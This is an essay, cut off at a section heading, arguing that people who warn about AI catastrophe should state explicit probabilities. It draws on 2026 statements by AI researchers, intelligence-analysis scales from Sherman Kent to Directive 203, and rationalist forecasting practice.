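# The case for stating explicit numerical probabilities of AI catastrophe

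## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe says

Some people who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) state the danger as a number, such as a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by a certain date. Others speak of a "serious risk" or a "real possibility", and some hold that nobody can justify a number for an event without precedent. Speakers use "AI catastrophe" to mean different very large harms caused by AI, such as human extinction, the death of 10% of humanity or the permanent loss of human control over AI systems. A person's estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and people who quote one often specify neither the kind of doom nor the deadline. Defenders of numbers argue that listeners interpret words too differently for words to convey the warning, and that people can check, compare and combine numbers in ways they cannot with phrases.

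Both ways of speaking reached a huge audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", he wrote of AI killing all humans, as quoted in Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). On 9 September, alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he saw "a meaningful risk" that fast progress would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

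A listener learns an event, a deadline and a minimum probability from Hubinger's sentence. His ">10%" rules out 1% but sets no upper limit, so he might think the chance is 11% or 90%. Christiano's event is loss of control, which is broader than extinction, and he adds that "most people could die" if it happens. A listener also learns that he thinks it could come soon and that the risk is large enough to matter, but not how large. "Meaningful" mixes a judgement of likelihood with a judgement of what deserves attention, so someone could reasonably use it for a 1% chance of losing control of the world or reserve it for 30%.

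In a footnote, Christiano put the probability at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said the figures expressed his subjective beliefs and did not come from a model. The summary line of *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) includes the phrase "very near term" but not the figures. Unlike the phrase, the figures show how he expected the risk to change. A constant 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so 15% means that he expected the second and third years to be more dangerous than the first, averaging nearly 6% a year.

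### Credence, odds and bets

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 100%. The idea is standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes how philosophers model opinions as subjective probabilities and learning as updating them. Probability can also mean frequency, such as the share of coin tosses that land heads in a long run. On the frequency view, human extinction has no probability without a series of similar cases. But a person can have a credence about a single event, because a credence describes how strongly they expect it given their information. People hold credences about the next presidential election, for example, though it will happen only once.

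In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that Hubinger's figure is not a statistic and that nobody measured anything. That is accurate, but Hubinger had not offered a statistic. Whether a credence based on so little data is worth stating is a separate question, and the critics' main objection is that such numbers are guesses.

Odds express the same belief as a ratio. A credence of *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, so 10% is nine to one against, and Christiano's 4% is twenty-four to one against. Odds also indicate which bets a person should accept. If a ticket pays $100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, a person with a credence of 10% should consider $10 a fair price for it, and should gladly buy it at $5 or sell it at $20. This ties the number to behavior, so someone who claims 10% but would not pay even $1 for the ticket probably does not believe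 10%.

A bet on human extinction fails because nobody would be left to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* point out that a bet cannot elicit someone's probability for any unverifiable event, and conclude that the betting interpretation is incomplete. Paying the believer in advance partly solves the problem. A sceptic gives the believer $100 today, and the believer repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still here. If the believer puts the chance of extinction in that time at 10%, the fair repayment, ignoring ordinary interest, is $100 ÷ 0.9, or about $111. That adds only about 1% a year, much less than the usual interest on a loan, so a wager is a poor way to measure the belief, even though the belief is coherent.

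### Event, horizon, conditions and owner

A probability is usable when it is stated with the event, the horizon (the date by which the event must happen), the conditions the speaker assumes, and the person whose credence it is. Hubinger's post was short and fairly complete, but reporters and critics lost or altered most of these details within a week.

The event is the part of a stated probability that is easiest to leave vague. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%. But according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly",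 which need not mean that everyone dies. Extinction is only one way for things to go really badly, so a person's probability of extinction cannot be higher than their probability of the broader outcome, and may be far lower.

The CBS News (2026) headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, gives no time frame. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", perhaps by confusing it with Coxon's "end of the decade". If a 10% risk is spread evenly, this error raises the annual risk from about 1% over ten years to about 2.6% over roughly four.

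Conditions need a little more apparatus. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another holds. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A and B) ÷ P(B): among the futures in which B happens, the share in which A happens too. An unconditional probability averages over all the futures, weighting each by how likely the speaker thinks it. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone puts AI takeover at 20% if developers race and at 5% if they take strong precautions, and thinks there is one chance in three that they race. The overall credence is then

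(1/3 × 20%) + (2/3 × 5%) = 10%.

Someone who hears only "10%" cannot work out the 20% and the 5%, the figures a government would want when deciding whether to require the precautions.

Real statements mix conditional and unconditional probabilities. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) reported Hubinger's figure as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition absent from Hubinger's own sentence, and changed "more than 10%" to 10%. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects disaster by default, are more careful. In *The Problem*, they give their number as the likelihood of extinction "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response".

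In November 2026 Christiano gave both unconditional and conditional probabilities in one conversation. He told Patel (2026), in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, that takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if nobody slows down. Dividing the 10% by one third does not give his probability that superintelligence would lead to takeover, because the one in three assumes no slowdown and the 10% does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if the industry presses ahead as fast as it can. This is consistent with the 10% figure, which does not assume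 that the industry does so.

The last thing to establish is whose probability it is. Coxon wrote about what "the people building AI" believe and Hubinger began with "we", but only the words "I personally" came with a number. The belief that AI *could* kill everyone is compatible with any credence above zero, so the "we" commits Hubinger's colleagues to very little. The same person may also give two different numbers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere that "I actually think the risk is more than 50%". The second remark has no deadline, which may explain some of the gap. But a listener who wants Hinton's credence should prefer the second figure, because the first is the advice he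 thinks it reasonable to give.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Once a number has all four parts, someone can compare it with what happens. A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. If humanity is still here in 2036, that doesn't prove that a person who said 10% was wrong. Many forecasts together can show how well someone is calibrated, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives many events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen.

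The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose two of ten possible events occur. One forecaster gives 20% to every event. She is perfectly calibrated, and her score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.16. Another gives 70% to the two that occur and 10% to the other eight, for a score of (2 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 = 0.026. He is worse calibrated, since all of his 70% events happened and none of his 10% events did, but his forecasts are clearly more useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes mention this weakness of calibration as a measure, that one set of probabilities can be better calibrated than another that is closer to the truth on every claim. The Brier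 score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

### How the number was received

Much of the reaction to Hubinger's sentence concerned giving a number at all. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI backed the warning, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". Gaydio reported that the former British minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. It also reported that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, a qualification that many retellings omitted. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, took the warning as something close to a threat, judging by the title of Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

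Axios attributed some of this to a difference in how people use the number. Inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it with the risks they accept elsewhere, and nobody would board an aircraft whose maker gave it a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The outsiders may not be misunderstanding the number, because a 10% credence justifies the same bets even when it comes from great uncertainty.

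In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates what recruiting mathematicians to safety research could achieve. If it cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, it would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Readers can't do this calculation with a phrase like "meaningful risk", which is also easier to live with than a number. Gowers admits that he avoided the subject because he feared what believing in, say, a 30% chance within five years would require of him.

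One view in the dispute is that Hubinger was right to give a number but should have given a fuller one. Another is that speakers should use either a fixed vocabulary, meaning an official list of probability words each tied to a numerical range, or a coarse estimate, meaning a broad band or an order of magnitude. Coarse estimates can be read in different ways, as Christiano's "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" shows. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, presented it as a point estimate, which would make it more than double September's 4%. But 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%, so 4% was already closer to 10% by ratio, and Christiano's estimate may hardly have changed.

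The remaining view is that he should have given no probability. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) thinks it is reasonable to warn the public and explain how things could go wrong, and that subjective probabilities help technical people compare and update their beliefs. But Gold objects to stating them in public, because most people will take "10%" from the head of alignment science for an expert estimate based on evidence.

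Evidence can inform much of this debate. It may help show whether listeners understand probability words in the same way, which Sherman Kent of the CIA had reason to doubt after his colleagues agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" but meant different odds by it. It may also help show whether listeners understand numbers as speakers intend or give them false authority, as Gold fears, whether anyone can score a forecast of catastrophe before it is too late to be useful, and whether "4%" conveys any more information than "a few percent". Defenders of numbers expect them to reveal disagreements between people who would sign the same warning. They also expect gains from pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one figure, for example by taking the median. Shendruk objects that pooling baseless numbers yields "a single baseless number".

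## The reform of vague wording in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts were arguing about phrases like "meaningful risk" decades before AI researchers were. Analysts have to tell officials how likely something is, usually on thin evidence, and the officials may send troops based on the answer. Defenders of numerical probabilities often cite intelligence reformers, but the first of these, Sherman Kent, proposed better words rather than percentages. The agencies that adopted his idea have mostly continued to use words.

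### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates, where Kent was deputy head, concluded that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he and his colleagues had in mind. Kent recalls in his 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, that he put his own odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely.

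Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between. Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, found this more worrying than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the members had worked on the text together. The estimate was the office's twenty-ninth, and Kent wondered whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on sentences without agreeing on what those sentences meant.

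He partly blamed timidity. Analysts hate making a difficult estimate, he wrote, so they look for an expression that seems definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility", such as "serious possibility".

### Kent's table and the poets

Kent and Foster first wrote down eleven phrases and attached odds to each. They soon saw that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them in the wording. They then started from the odds and used only five gradations. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about six points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about five. "Probable" meant 75%, "chances about even" 50% and "probably not" 30%, with margins of ten or twelve points.

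Kent reserved the word "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible, but for which analysts had no basis for giving odds, perhaps because the foreign government had not yet made up its mind. He wanted analysts to call such an event "possible" without adding an adjective or odds. "Serious possibility" broke this rule by hinting at odds without giving them. Kent's position therefore only partly supports people who want a number for everything. Someone who believes that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe could follow him by writing that one is possible, though not that it is "a real possibility".

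Officials rarely accepted this kind of answer. They told the estimators they needed the figures for planning and would get them elsewhere if necessary. Kent's office once had to compile tables on how a foreign power might divide a future nuclear stockpile among weapons that did not exist yet. It printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated them from the text. The precaution looks sensible given that a September 2026 headline reported Hubinger's 10% figure without its deadline.

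Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", and admitted that he meant "poets" as a mild insult. The poets thought that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general idea, and that loose expressions such as "may well" had a flavour worth keeping. One of them told Kent that he was siding with sociologists, who use artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". Their best argument was that there are probably as many poets reading estimates as writing them, and a poet will not notice that "probable" means 75%. Kent had no answer to this, but wrote that he was "not reconciled" to it and deplored it.

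Some colleagues liked the table and pasted it on their office walls, and others laughed at it. Foster left early, and Kent gave up the idea of printing it in every estimate. The table was also hard to enforce. Writers found five phrases too few and kept adding synonyms, and nobody was going to tell the director of the CIA that he could not use wording he had just written himself. Other parts of the intelligence world had their own scales. Photo-interpreters, for example, used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable".

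Even perfect wording would only have made estimates clearer, not more accurate. In September 1962, Kent's Board published an estimate arguing that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. The CIA's collection *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994) ranks this error among the greatest in the history of American intelligence.

### "A fair chance"

Early in 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to review a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the Chiefs privately put the probability of success at about 30%. In their memorandum, they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, who led the review, later explained that they had expected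 people to read this as "not too good". Kennedy read it as good odds. The invasion failed at the Bay of Pigs in April, and in 1977 Gray still regretted not insisting on figures.

The episode is the reformers' favourite example, and it is a good one, but a number in that sentence would not have fixed every problem. The same memorandum rated the chance of initial military success favourably but made ultimate success depend on a popular uprising or reinforcements. According to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom 1998), the Chiefs also toned down the doubts of Gray's committee because they were unwilling to criticise another agency's operation unless asked. The "fair chance" was for a landing at Trinidad, near mountains where the exiles could join guerrillas. Kennedy later insisted on a quieter site, and the CIA chose one surrounded by swamps.

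Officers who inspected the exiles' training camp put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15, and reported that the landing would fail without surprise. Taken literally, this limits the chance of success to about 15%. The Chiefs nevertheless told the president that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success". If Kennedy had read "30%" in February, he would have found it much harder to see an endorsement. But the officers' odds had no such effect, because the Chiefs did not treat the risk of losing surprise as serious when they wrote their report.

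### A trial of percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, went further than Kent. It had already printed his table inside the covers of its estimates. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) recounts that some of the agency's leaders then began to ask why analysts could not use percentages as weather forecasters did. In January 1976 the DIA started adding percentages to the judgements in some of its reports, along with a letter from A to C for confidence in the source material. Of the 750 readers it asked about the trial, 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the agency extended percentages to every major judgement in one of its main series of reports.

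The practice continued until at least August 1977 and then faded, mainly, Marchio thinks, because its patrons left. Demand was also weak. In 1977 a study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found them content with "probably" and "likely", although these words did not mean the same thing to everyone. Nobody mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow. The earlier enthusiasm came from the 17% of readers who replied, and they may have been the ones who already liked numbers. One DIA analyst also recalled that the agency did not consistently track whether its judgements turned out to be right, so it lost one of the main advantages of giving percentages.

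### From Iraq to the current standards

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies wrote "we assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of several chemical weapons. Friedman and colleagues point out that "we assess" and "we judge" indicate that a judgement is uncertain but not how uncertain. After the invasion of Iraq uncovered no such weapons, a presidential commission in 2005 called for routine ways of quantifying uncertainty. The agencies first responded with a page explaining their vocabulary, which ranked the words by likelihood but gave no figures. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended attaching numerical probabilities to forecasts "whenever possible".

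The standard that followed is closer to Kent's approach. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), gives analysts a fixed vocabulary for seven bands of likelihood, with two sets of terms to choose from. They may not mix the sets without a disclaimer. They must also separate likelihood, which describes the event, from confidence, which describes how good the basis for the judgement is. An analyst therefore cannot write "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", because a reader might confuse the two.

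British Defence Intelligence developed a similar "probability yardstick" in the early 2000s, and the British agencies now use an updated form. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), guidance from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), gives the current version. This version also has seven bands, but with gaps between them, which Defence Intelligence (2023) says are meant to avoid "a false impression of accuracy".

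| Kent, 1964 | US Directive 203 (ODNI) | UK yardstick (PHIA) |
|---|---|---|
| – | Almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| – | – | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% |
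| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | – |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely / probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| – | Very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% |

The two modern scales differ slightly. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and "a realistic possibility" on the British one, which has no term for an even chance. Kent wanted to ban phrases like "realistic possibility", though this one now has a definition. An article in The Cipher Brief proposes another set of bands for American analysts, in which "possible" means 30–50%.

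For AI catastrophe, the problem is at the low end of the scales. An American analyst would have to call a 10% chance that AI kills everyone "very unlikely", a British one "highly unlikely", and Kent "almost certainly not". Christiano's 4% for loss of control within a year would be "remote" on both the American and British scales. These terms are correct by the tables, but a reader would hardly guess that the speaker was warning of a serious danger. Kent noticed a milder form of this problem, conceding in a footnote that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" would sound more negative than the analyst intended, and that avoiding this would take extra words. The terms also fail to distinguish small risks from one another. "Remote chance" covers both 0.01% and 4%, which is four hundred times as large. That difference matters a great deal for human extinction, though it seldom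 does for a foreign army's next move.

### The odds on Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, the CIA was trying to work out whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and President Obama received estimates as percentages. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reconstructs the debate from journalists' accounts. The leader of the CIA team put the chance at 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. Most estimates were about 80%, and a few were as low as 40% or 30%. Mark Bowden, the journalist who reported most of these figures, gave the low end as 20% in an interview carried by BTPM (2012). Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and put the chance at 50-50.

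Friedman and Zeckhauser think that he drew the wrong conclusion from the numbers. If you find estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable, your position is like drawing a marble from one of two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%, without knowing which is which. The chance of drawing red is 60%. If you act on any other figure, you are trusting one of the estimates more than the other. By the same reasoning, equal weights on 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% give 69%. The calculation assumes that everyone has seen the same evidence. If two analysts have each found a different sign of a coming attack, the right figure may be higher than either of theirs.

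There were reasons to go above 69%, and Obama's 50-50 arguably gave the most weight to the least credible estimates. The lowest estimates came from a "red team" whose job was to find weaknesses in the evidence. Friedman recounts in WUSF's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) that Morell told Obama he was deliberately lowering his own figure because he remembered the Iraq weapons estimate.

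The economist John Kay argues in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama's "50-50" was an acknowledgement that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not a probability of 0.5. Kay is probably right, since Obama called it "a 55-45 situation" on television and immediately added that nobody could place bin Laden there definitively. But the odds may still have been useful to him. A raid that was worth the danger at 80% might not have been at 20%, so by sending the helicopters Obama was treating the chance as high enough.

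Bin Laden was there, but that cannot settle whether 60% or 95% was the better estimate. The range of opinion would have been visible even without numbers. In the terms of the later directive, the advisers would have been divided between "unlikely", "likely" and something near "almost certain". Obama lacked a way to use the disagreement. Friedman suggested telling the president that the chance was 65%, that individual estimates ran from 40% to 95%, and that, after nine months and some forty reviews, further work was unlikely to change the figure much. From the last point, he could have judged whether it was worth waiting.

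### Forecasts that nobody can prove wrong

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a different complaint, that vague forecasts can't be proven wrong. A forecaster who says that a war "could" break out can take credit if it does, and can say that they only called it possible if it doesn't. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, Tetlock adds that forecasters have good reason to be vague, because people wrongly treat a 70% forecast as a mistake whenever the event doesn't happen.

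The invasion considered in the Yugoslav estimate never happened, so the probabilities the Board members had in mind can be scored against that outcome. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the member who had meant 20% would get 0.04, Kent with his 65% would get 0.42, and the member who had meant 80% would get 0.64. But they had all approved the same sentence, which nobody can score. The Board therefore could not learn from the result which members to listen to next time, and the members could not learn much from it either.

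Much of this criticism does not apply to Directive 203, because an agency can collect all the events that its analysts called "likely" and check whether between 55% and 80% of them happened. ODNI gives the chance to assess accuracy as a reason for clear language. Friedman and colleagues also cite a study of Canadian intelligence reports that found the reports' forecasts surprisingly well calibrated. Tetlock's complaint is a strong objection to "could" and "serious possibility", but the only problem it identifies with a fixed vocabulary is that the scoring is less precise than it needs to be.

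In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the American intelligence services, began a series of forecasting tournaments that made it possible to measure how much less precise verbal estimates are than numerical ones. In the tournaments, which ran until 2015, IARPA asked questions such as whether particular candidates would win Russia's 2012 presidential election, or whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. IARPA required only that the wording be precise enough for a judge to say afterwards what had happened, and did not choose questions to suit statistical models. Forecasters had to answer with numerical probabilities.

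Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers entered a team called the Good Judgment Project. They randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in groups, and gave some an hour's training that covered base rates and common biases. Friedman, Tetlock, Mellers and others later analysed 888,328 of the project's forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions. They found that the forecasts became less accurate when rounded into the agencies' verbal bands.

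### The case for a fixed vocabulary

The agencies' strongest argument against percentages is that they can mislead readers about how much the analyst knows. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA military analyst, told WUSF that the agency had "a real injunction" against numbers when he worked there. He said a forecast of 67% "sounds really precise" and makes it seem that analysts know what will happen when they do not. Mark Lowenthal, in a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction. Similarly, PHIA officially prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data.

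Words also fit into the prose that busy officials read, and PHIA chose terms and ranges to match an average reader's understanding as closely as it could. Because analysts using the yardstick must pick a band, they can't just write "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which is PHIA's own example of a judgement with no definite meaning. To convey humility, British analysts, as well as choosing their words, add a confidence rating of high, moderate or low, based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. A bare "10%" includes no such rating, and adding "low confidence" to Hubinger's figure might have answered some of the critics who took it for a measurement.

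People who want percentages reply that an analyst can write "about 10%, with low confidence", and that the official tables already use numbers. Under Directive 203, a writer choosing between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance" has to decide whether the probability is above or below 45%, and evidence too poor to support a percentage is also too poor to support that decision. The gaps between the ranges in the British table reduce this problem, but they leave an analyst who believes the probability is 7% or 50% with no term to use. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a number only reports the analyst's belief, and that a verbal band makes the report less precise but no more cautious.

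This is a strong reply to the charge that percentages are dishonest, but it does not show that readers will interpret them as intended. Both sides agree that a probability word should stand for a range of numbers and that writers should explain the basis for their judgement. They disagree about whether readers apply the official definitions when reading a report, whether "10%" makes them trust the analyst too much, and whether the extra detail is worth that risk.

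Reformers have never settled what an analyst should do when the evidence seems too poor to support any odds. Kent's answer was to write "possible" without a modifier. The explanatory page that American agencies adopted after Iraq used "might" for events whose likelihood they could not assess. The seven bands of Directive 203 include no equivalent. Friedman and Zeckhauser would see no need for one, since they hold that a person can always put a number on a belief, however poor the evidence. They accept that an analyst may prefer not to give a number, but the official who has to act will then estimate the odds instead, probably knowing less about the subject than the analyst.

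## How rationalists and effective altruists came to state credences about AI

Friedman and Zeckhauser's view that a person can put a number on any belief goes back to philosophers and mathematicians of the 1920s and 1930s. Putting numbers on beliefs became a daily habit much later, in two overlapping communities. Rationalists want to reason more accurately and correct their own biases, and from about 2007 they gathered around two group blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Effective altruists try to use their money and time where they help others most. The blogger Scott Alexander (2021), reviewing *The Scout Mindset*, recalls that most of the early rationalists moved on around 2012, some to AI and others to effective altruism.

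### Bets and degrees of belief

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by the odds at which its holder would bet. He noticed that some combinations of beliefs guarantee a loss, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved this independently a few years later. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. She should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and another $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it stays dry. If she buys both, she spends $120 and gets back $100 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and credences that break the laws of probability expose their holder to one.

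The Dutch book argument doesn't establish which probability a person should give AI catastrophe. Someone who gives it 1% and its absence 99% is safe from a Dutch book, and so is someone who gives them 90% and 10%. The argument also assumes that a person will buy or sell a ticket at the same price. Someone who would buy at $5 but sell only at $40 can also avoid a sure loss, and she has a range rather than a single number.

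Rationalists took their answer to the frequency view of probability from the American physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated probability as an extension of logic to incomplete information. In his view, "50% heads" describes what a person knows about a coin rather than a property of the coin.

### Predictions, bets and charity

The economist Robin Hanson, who started Overcoming Bias in 2006, had argued since the 1990s that people should bet on disputed scientific claims. People can usually exaggerate without penalty, but they lose money if they bet on an exaggeration, and the odds show everyone else what informed people believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote many of the blog's early posts and then founded LessWrong, argued for a more basic requirement in a 2007 post: beliefs should "pay rent" by leading people to expect particular experiences. Two people who argue about whether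 a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest don't disagree about the world if they expect the same experiences.

In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky describes how people put these ideas into practice. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, and later helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. His first step is to turn an opinion into a prediction. "This bill is bad for America" might become "this bill will lead to a debt crisis, a recession or inflation above 3% within two years". The second is to imagine a ticket that pays $100 if the prediction comes true. Karnofsky wouldn't pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, and he wouldn't sell it for $20, so his credence is between 20% and 80%. He would start at 50% and do some research.

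The other practices provide feedback. In calibration training, people answer many questions, state how sure they are of each answer, and see how often they were right. Karnofsky reports that most start out badly overconfident and improve quickly. Alexander used to publish a list of predictions each year, about world events and his own life, and score them afterwards. When two people disagree, they are supposed to share their evidence and then bet on any remaining disagreement, or at least write it down and check later.

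Effective altruists also wanted numbers so that they could compare ways of doing good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $1 million campaign has a 5% chance of passing a law that would save 1,000 lives. The campaign saves 50 lives in expectation, at $20,000 each, and a donor can compare that figure with the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets. Karnofsky applied the same arithmetic to seeing friends indoors in early 2021. He put his chance of catching COVID-19 at 1 in 2,000 and the harm at about 80 lost days of life, so the expected loss from the visit was about an hour of life.

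He is an enthusiast, but he calls the approach a social technology with "little evidence behind it and a thin track record". He also worries about what he calls modesty probabilities. People who have learned never to be too confident may give a probability of 1% or 10% to something they find almost impossible, "just because who knows". A listener who hears a 10% chance of AI catastrophe can't tell whether the speaker has weighed the arguments or is just reluctant to say zero.

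### Yudkowsky's advice against made-up numbers

The best-known early objection came from Yudkowsky, one of the founders. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (July 2008), he advised against inventing a probability without a decent basis for it, writing that "Numbers should come from numbers". Masrani's critical essay *The Credence Assumption* (2021) quotes a line from this post, "The laws of probability are laws, not suggestions", as an example of rationalist doctrine. But Yudkowsky went on to say that people often can't compute what the laws require. He thought that a gut feeling of uncertainty often works better if nobody turns it into a number, just as a fielder does better to run for the ball by instinct than to calculate a probability for each place it could land.

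His example was an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A conference speaker had given at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the physicists' safety analysis was wrong and, if it was, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world, for a combined chance of at least 1 in a million. Yudkowsky accepted that the analysis could be wrong and that nobody knew what would happen if it was. But he objected to the numbers because he thought they gave shaky reasoning "an undue air of authority". He also thought they implied that another physics paper could lower the risk enough, when in his view the speaker would have given the same numbers whatever physicists had published.

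Yudkowsky admitted that his views on the Large Hadron Collider were inconsistent. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him more than the collider did, yet he did not think he could make a million statements as well supported as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only once. He did not resolve the contradiction, because changing one belief to match another makes a person consistent without making them more accurate.

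Hanson disagreed in a comment on the post. He argued that most reasoning about social matters doesn't start from numbers, so under Yudkowsky's rule he couldn't give numbers for most of what he thinks about. He would rather "pick a number out of the air" and revise it as soon as it fits badly with his other numbers. Yudkowsky had also remarked, perhaps as a joke, that he was 75% sure the speaker would have used the same numbers regardless. Another commenter found this figure useful, because without it he would have thought Yudkowsky was surer.

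The forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015 mostly support Hanson. Many of the participants' probabilities came from judgement rather than calculation, and the good forecasters were accurate enough that rounding their answers lost information. "Numbers should come from numbers" is therefore too strict as a general rule. But forecasters in the tournaments learned within months whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback on predictions about the end of the world. Yudkowsky's complaint about the physics papers suggests a more useful test, under which a number is a modesty probability if no evidence would make the speaker change it.

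### Alexander's defence

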